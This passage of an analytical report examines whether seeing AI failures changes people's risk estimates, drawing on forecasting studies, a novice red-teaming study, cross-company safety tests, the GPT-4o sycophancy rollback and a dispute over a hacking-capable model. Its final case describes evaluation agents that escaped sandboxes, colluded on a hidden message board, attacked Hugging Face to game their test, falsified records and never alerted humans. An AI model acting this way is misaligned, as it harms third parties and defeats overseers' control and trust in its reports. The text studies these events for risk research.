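The scales did not measure beliefs about AI, which came up only in the interviews afterwards. Most participants had known little about AI's dangers beyond news stories about chatbots inventing facts. One said that vague risks had turned into "concrete, visible threats". Another had thought it would be impossible to get harmful language out of the chatbot. Surprised by how smoothly it complied, this participant concluded that people could easily misuse the technology. This fits the theory that people change their beliefs when results differ from their expectations. Some participants, however, found it reassuring when the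 chatbot refused.

Some participants drew conclusions their evidence couldn't support. They took the chatbot's insults as a sign of what most people secretly think, and one said the AI seemed to be "aggregating the thoughts of the majority". But they had deliberately provoked the insults, most often by telling the chatbot to play a prejudiced character.

The study had no control group and no follow-up, and the researchers did not ask participants for probabilities. The opening lesson had already described real cases of discriminatory AI, and many participants had joined to learn about AI's hidden dangers. The interviews are therefore good evidence that provoking failures can make a risk vivid to a beginner, but they don't show how much anyone's risk estimate changed or whether the change lasted. A professional red-teamer, who expects attacks to work, would probably not have been surprised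 by 52 successes in 82 attempts.

Newcomers can also change their minds without seeing a model do anything. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who already knew the subject well changed their views less.

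That audience chose to attend and answered right after a persuasive evening, so some of the 20-point change may have faded within a week. Still, the result complicates the exposure explanation, because new red-teamers spend their first months listening to experienced colleagues as well as watching models fail. If their estimates rose in that time, those conversations could be the cause. A study of exposure would have to separate the two effects, for example by comparing recruits who run attacks with recruits who only attend the team's meetings.

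### Eight weeks of debate

People who have already thought hard about AI risk are much harder to persuade. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 of them to try to resolve their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

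The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Both groups considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

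The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement.

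The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts for substantive reasons and four lowered them. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but news influenced some of them more than their opponents did. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

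The institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, so they were likely to be hard to persuade. But this kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

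### Which events would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are events whose outcome would change someone's forecast. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each person's implied forecast of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives group medians for six events that could happen by 2030.

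| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change theirs | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
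| Technology capable of causing human extinction is in prospect | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The event in the first row is that METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group finds a model that can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Evaluators produce this kind of evidence, and it was expected to narrow the disagreement most. For the median pair of opponents, the expected gap falls from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, once they learn whether the event happened.

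This sounds like almost nothing, partly because it is measured in percentage points. If METR did find such a model, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's estimate would then be 25 times the sceptics', down from about 250 times, but the gap would still be 24 percentage points. A tenfold increase would matter to anyone deciding whether to buy insurance against a catastrophe.

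Logic also limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The sceptics thought METR's finding very unlikely, so it adds little to the change they should expect, even though it would affect them a great deal. People who say that no likely evidence would move them much may be saying so because their estimate is low, rather than because they are unwilling to change it.

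The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments about AI risk but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Neither group expected to learn much about catastrophe from evidence of ordinary ability, such as new mathematics or faster economic growth. A product analyst who watches a model get steadily better at its job could therefore completely revise their expectations of its usefulness and, by either group's standards, still have no reason to change their view of the long-run danger.

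Each side was also sensitive to the views of people it trusted. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the concerned group's was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted person's change of mind would signal surprising new information. Similarly, a red-teamer's report might change few minds in a company's product team until an engineer the team respects takes it seriously.

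### Forecasts that have come due

It will be decades before anyone knows whether the sceptics or the concerned group were right about 2100, but the outcomes of some shorter-term forecasts are already known. In 2022 the institute ran a larger tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted events related to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%.

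By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and specialists had given it 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%.

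The specialists' better forecasts on the four AI questions may be only modest evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. On each question, they gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But all four questions measure the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and the combined ratio should be much nearer to the individual ones.

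Predicting AI progress accurately also doesn't show that someone is right about the danger. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between participants' accuracy and how much long-run risk they saw. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is a weak test of who understands AI best. But the result does mean that a good record on short-term questions can't yet settle the argument about risk by 2100.

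Forecasters seem to have got better at predicting benchmarks since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions with results for five tests, and the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four. On the fifth, a test of hacking skill called Cybench, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low, probably partly because many of them thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores. Unlike people inside the companies, they had to guess what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

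### What people say they would believe

Most of the figures in the table of cruxes are conditional forecasts, in which people predict what they would believe if something happened. Nobody has yet observed whether they would. Such forecasts can be a poor guide to how people actually change their minds, and research on AI and biological weapons lets us compare predicted changes in belief with actual ones.

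*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI came to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

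Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's model o3 had already reached it, in April 2025. An expert who stuck to the conditional forecast should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that people in the field did not revise their estimates that way. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a very similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%.

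The two surveys had different samples, so they don't prove that anyone failed to follow through. Some respondents may not have known about o3. Others may have decided that the test meant less than they had thought once a model passed it. That could be a reasonable correction or a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, and the figures don't show which.

Conditional forecasts are also unstable because people have to imagine the rest of the world in which the event happens. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group considered "escalating warning shots", meaning AI disasters with growing numbers of deaths. With about ten minutes for the question, their median forecast of existential catastrophe after such events was 37%. With about an hour and a more carefully worded question, it was 17%, which was lower than their forecast if no such disasters happened. They may have realised that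 disasters would frighten governments into acting. The wording had changed too, but a 20-point difference is a reason to be cautious about using such answers to predict how people would react.

### What people believed after a trial

Parry and colleagues also observed a real change of mind. Their survey was about a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

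The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists, who know laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%. There were only 17 of them, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that people who know a technique well can judge how hard a beginner will find it.

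Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers about how future trials would affect the risk also became noticeably more alike.

The modest change was appropriate to the evidence. The two success rates correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. The trial shows that AI did not raise novices' success rate anywhere near the 27% that forecasters expected, but with so few successes, it can't rule out that AI doubled their chances. It also tested models that are now well out of date. Respondents said that if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

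This is the best evidence in these studies that a test result can change specialists' estimates of a risk. However, forecasters saw one another's predictions as well as the results, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing either, so some of the agreement may have come from forecasters moving towards their peers' average.

Colleagues could also disagree because they have seen only one of the two kinds of biological test. One might have read only that o3 matched leading virologists, and another only that novices with AI did no better in the trial than novices without it. Both results are genuine, but they measure different things. Together they suggest that most novices were held back by something other than not knowing the answers to written questions.

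### One result and several theories

People who see the same result may still disagree about what it implies for untested cases. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 questions about biological weapons and it answers them all correctly. The evaluator can't tell from this score alone whether the model could help with other questions, because a model that had only memorized the 200 answers would get the same score.

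A model that fails every question may lack the ability being tested, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately given bad answers, in which case it could still help a terrorist the next day. The answers alone can't show which is true, just as a passing score can't show whether the model would do as well outside the test. Evaluators rule out the alternative by assuming, for example, that models of this kind generalise or don't hide their abilities, and people who hold different assumptions will interpret the same score differently.

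Evaluations are still useful even though they depend on assumptions, as all experiments do. No one seriously thinks a modern language model is just a table of stored answers, and an evaluator can test an assumption by writing new questions after the first test or by examining the model's internal computations. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because recent models often recognise them. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that, in a similar situation, people who see the same data may never agree.

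Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that something similar affected their cruxes. When they imagine an AI resisting shutdown, people who expect dangerous AI might picture it defying a powerful government, while others might picture a harmless case that only technically meets the definition. Two coworkers can agree in advance that resistance to shutdown would be alarming, then see a model block a shutdown command in a test and disagree about whether it counts.

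A study of public debate suggests that long-run disagreements depend mostly on such theories. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models listed the premises behind each conclusion and classified them as current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions or values. They then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs and looked for the premises on which each pair's disagreement depended.

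On existential risk, 40% of these basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Current facts made up 39% of the premises, so the two sides disputed them about half as often as that share would suggest. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

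If people disagreed mainly because they had seen different model behaviour, disputes over current facts should be more common than the analysis found. This is fairly weak evidence against exposure as the main cause of disagreement about existential risk, because the analysis shows where two arguments diverge but not how each speaker came to hold their premises. Someone who has watched a dozen safeguards fail may express that experience as the belief that safeguards don't keep up, which the models would class as causal.

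Podcast guests also talk about AI in general. A red-teamer and a product analyst discussing whether to release a particular model have more facts to disagree about, such as how often a jailbreak works and how many customers will try it. Nobody has analysed such discussions in the same way.

### Near-term harm and long-run catastrophe

Evidence can settle one disagreement and leave another almost unchanged. The answer to METR's question will be known in 2030, and the 24-point gap over whether evaluators would find a self-replicating model should then disappear, provided both sides accept the definition. The gap over existential catastrophe would be expected to shrink by only about one point.

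Risk from a given model is closer to the first kind of question. People can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, and can mostly agree beforehand on what a high or low rate would mean. New evidence should change beliefs about this risk when the result surprises people and they trust whoever produced it. The laboratory trial met both conditions and led two in five forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, although such an outbreak is rare and several steps removed from the tasks in the trial.

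Drawing conclusions about existential risk from a single test result requires many more assumptions than drawing conclusions about the next release, including assumptions about future models, human responses and how failures spread. A red-teamer who finds many serious failures in a month could reasonably become much more worried about the next release without changing their view of existential risk by 2100. Employers who want to know whether a job has changed someone's beliefs should ask about both risks, because the answer about one is a poor guide to the other.

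None of these studies randomly assigned who saw what a model can do. Active Site randomly assigned its novices, but not the forecasters who read the results. A developer could run such an experiment within a few months by randomly assigning willing product staff to spend two weeks attacking a model, reading a random sample of ordinary conversations, or doing their usual work. Everyone would estimate the rate of one specified harm and the chance of a catastrophe before the two weeks, right after them and three months later. Because assignment would be random, differences in pay, prior beliefs or who chooses red-teaming could not explain a gap that opened between the groups.

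## Cases in which groups with different access judged the same system

Until a developer runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is a real dispute in which people with different access judged the same system. Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 have enough public documentation to show what each group saw, what it concluded and what happened next.

Like the accidents that Vaughan and Turner studied, these cases can show how evidence could plausibly lead to a judgement, but not how often it does. Outsiders mostly hear about a case when people disagreed or something went wrong. If testers and product staff agreed about 95 of a company's 100 releases, the published cases would come almost entirely from the other five.

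### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

The OpenAI staff who approved the launch had three main kinds of evidence. Expert testers had spent a long time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Results from automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model harms people who are not attacking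 it.

Staff at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had identified the problem precisely. The testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' impressions, and it completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use had shown that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

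A larger A/B test would probably not have caught the problem. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model more agreeable. OpenAI then used the same ratings as one of its measures in the A/B test. Users who enjoy flattery will rate it highly in both training and the test, so ten times as many users would have produced the same favourable result with more precision. The testers saw far fewer conversations, but they were comparing the replies with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

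Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. OpenAI also says the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good.

It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' doubts about this one proved right, but OpenAI's review doesn't report how testers felt about the others. If they had found every update slightly off, their doubts about this one would have carried little information.

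Exposure explains why the testers and the users reacted differently. It is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision to launch, because the decision-makers knew about both the testers' doubts and the favourable numbers. Unlike the NASA officials who gave final approval for Challenger without hearing the engineers' objections, they knew of the objections and gave them too little weight. Incentives could account for that, since a product team is trying to increase user approval, and vague unease is a weak argument for delaying a product that users like.

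### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the GPT-4o case, different people within one company judged that company's model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results together that August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, so the testers saw more permissive systems than the public did. OpenAI warned that its tests were deliberately difficult, and it did not try to estimate how often any failure would happen in real use.

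The companies tested for somewhat different behaviours. OpenAI tested whether the models followed a developer's instructions, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed (pursued a hidden aim). According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic looked at sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. The table gives the main results.

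| Tested by | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conflicts between a developer's and a user's instructions | Both Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual questions | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini declined less often and invented more |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |
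| Anthropic | Alignment in general | o3 did better than Opus 4 in most respects |
| Anthropic | Help with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help than comparable Claude models |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that neither company concluded that any of the models was seriously misaligned. The companies differed more in what they emphasised. Anthropic was concerned that some of OpenAI's models gave detailed help with dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions on making drugs. OpenAI replied that these findings matched its existing research priorities and that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, was much better.

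OpenAI took the 70% figure as a sign that the Claude models recognised their own uncertainty, but also as a limit on their usefulness. A hospital might prefer a model that declines to answer to one that invents a dose, while a student looking up a minor historical figure might prefer the model that tries. In Ziosi and colleagues' terms, the two would disagree about risk evaluation, not risk analysis.

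Where a test came from also affected the results. For the test of conflicting instructions, human red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to other models. OpenAI therefore expected the Claude models to do well. A model may resist every attack that worked on another model and still have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, mentions that Claude did some of the grading in Anthropic's tests and that the set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

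In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models seemed weaker than o3, but they were about level once staff allowed for the automated grader's mistakes. Someone who had seen only the automated scores would have had a worse opinion of Claude than a colleague who had read the conversations.

Commercial rivalry, the obvious alternative explanation for any difference in the companies' judgements, does not seem to have determined the results. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, a result that VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* also highlights, and OpenAI ranked the Claude models first at handling conflicting instructions. Still, each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. The rivalry also continued, and Techzine noted that Anthropic had revoked access to its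 programming interface in a separate dispute.

The exercise seems to have changed few of OpenAI's views. The company wrote that Anthropic's results reinforced what it had already found internally, and it reported no revised estimate of risk. The specific results are also out of date, because both companies have replaced these models several times. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when they work as agents, and the 2025 rankings don't show which current models do this.

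### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but considered its hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

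Most outsiders could therefore read about the model but not use it. Opinions varied even among organisations that saw its results first-hand. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects several of their reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new type of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks.

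The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were much less impressed. The model found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, and several AI tools had already scanned it. The number of flaws a model finds depends on how many remain as well as on its skill, so curl's maintainers and Mozilla could both have been right about what they saw.

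The UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated targets instead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. AISI could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Quinn, reporting on the evaluation for the news site Digit, concluded from this that it was still unclear whether Anthropic's claims were right.

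People with no access also disagreed, although they were reading much the same documents. *How scary is Claude Mythos* goes through hundreds of pages that Anthropic had published, and its tone is openly alarmed. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The sceptic also asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, took a position between these two. He thought the model was roughly what one would expect given its size and the time that had passed, but had crossed a threshold beyond which such abilities become frightening.

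Exposure can't explain much of the disagreement among these outsiders. Their general views may explain more of it, and one heading in Zvi's article is "Everything Reinforces My Existing Predictions And Policy Preferences". Incentives may also play a part, particularly for the companies. Anthropic gains if customers and governments think its models are uniquely powerful. The security start-up AISLE gains if they think its rivals' models are unnecessary, and it reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

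Epoch AI tried to settle the dispute in June by compiling all the public evidence it could find. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already found, so the result is good evidence of a jump in that skill.

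Some of the disputants had also been discussing different models. Anthropic had produced an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one, and it gave the stronger one to the Glasswing organisations in April. Some published comparisons used the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so any difference was hard to see. The sceptics who relied on these comparisons had read them correctly but were wrong about the model that the organisations were using.

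It remained unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May, but this count is not adjusted for how hard organisations searched. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they were searching much harder than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

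On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Sceptics could in principle use it to test the claims themselves, but Anthropic said in its launch announcement that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. An outsider who found the public version unimpressive at hacking might therefore have been testing only the weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, released at the same time, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so neither side had much reason to change its mind.

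By then the evidence on exploitation had become clearer, mainly because new and harder benchmarks had appeared and AISI had tested the stronger version. It is less certain that people's views converged, because nobody asked the same group of insiders and outsiders for their estimates before and after June. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to criticism that his explainer had been alarmist by putting himself at "50/50" on whether it had been, which suggests some openness to the sceptics' case.

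Epoch AI reached its conclusion without special access to the model, relying on findings published by groups that had it, such as AISI and the Glasswing organisations. Comparing these reports revealed the confusion over versions, which someone who had tested only one version might have missed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym, a set of 898 software flaws that a model has to exploit, was one of the harder benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running this test on its own models, many agents broke out of their isolated environments and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

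OpenAI published its first account on July 21, two days after it noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers. It described this as pursuing a narrow goal to an extreme.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the records. Two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had isolated after the incident.

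METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although they should have had no contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To study why they joined, METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled about 60% as joining mainly to understand the program that would score their work, and about 30% as joining mainly to get solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.

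This differs from OpenAI's first account, but less than it may seem. When METR counted every motive, not just the main one, 97 of the 100 agents showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. METR considered the two motives hard to tell apart and had no time to check the labels carefully. Because so many agents pursued both, two careful readers of the same transcripts could easily have named different main motives.

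The distinction still matters for judging the danger, because an agent seeking only the answer to its own problem should stop once it has it, and many of these agents already had theirs. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat. They then spent days trying to make sure that the scorer would accept it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR searched all the transcripts and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

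On August 26, the day METR published its report, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It still names looking up solutions as a primary cause of the incident, but adds that many agents carried on in order to pass a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI's scorer made. This account is much closer to METR's than OpenAI's first one was. OpenAI had by then spent another month investigating, and METR's work had informed the new account, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the change.

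The share of agents that misbehaved depends heavily on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them. The 90% figure is better evidence of how an agent behaves once it meets a group of cheating peers. Most of the other agents never found the board, so the 3.5% figure doesn't show that they would have refused to join.

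The test was also unusual in that its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An engineer could reasonably infer from this that the agents would behave better with solvable tasks. A more worried colleague might reply that customers also set impossible tasks without knowing it.

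METR says that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise its report. On the first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way would consist largely of attackers, so it couldn't show what share of agents had joined the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. This is the clearest effect of exposure in the four cases, because the investigators stayed the same while their evidence changed. However, METR recorded changes in its account of events and gave no probability of future harm before or after.

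Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. OpenAI also called it a warning shot.

METR's remit, which it had agreed with OpenAI, did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

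There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. Because other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. About 7% of the agents in the transcripts had also falsified small parts of the records.

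OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the removals it describes, the report omits nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

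Differences in access within OpenAI may have mattered more than those between OpenAI and METR. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage in early July, the company took the affected system offline and repaired it. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. They allowed the tests to resume on July 7, and the agents set up a new board the next day.

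This closely resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The advice of June 27 supports that criticism, because the staff who gave it already had the evidence. They may have judged it harmless because agents in hacking tests often do strange things, or because stopping a large test is expensive. OpenAI's report doesn't explain their reasoning.

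OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so this is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI also introduced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

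Readers of the two August reports still disagreed about how serious the underlying problem was. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for publishing a technical report that, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning. Exposure could contribute to such disagreement, since someone who reads agents discussing whether to sacrifice themselves for the group may be more alarmed than someone who reads a list of security failures. But the commentator had read both reports and OpenAI's staff had the original records, so seeing more of the evidence can't explain why the commentator was more alarmed.

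## Does deeper access for evaluators narrow the disagreement?

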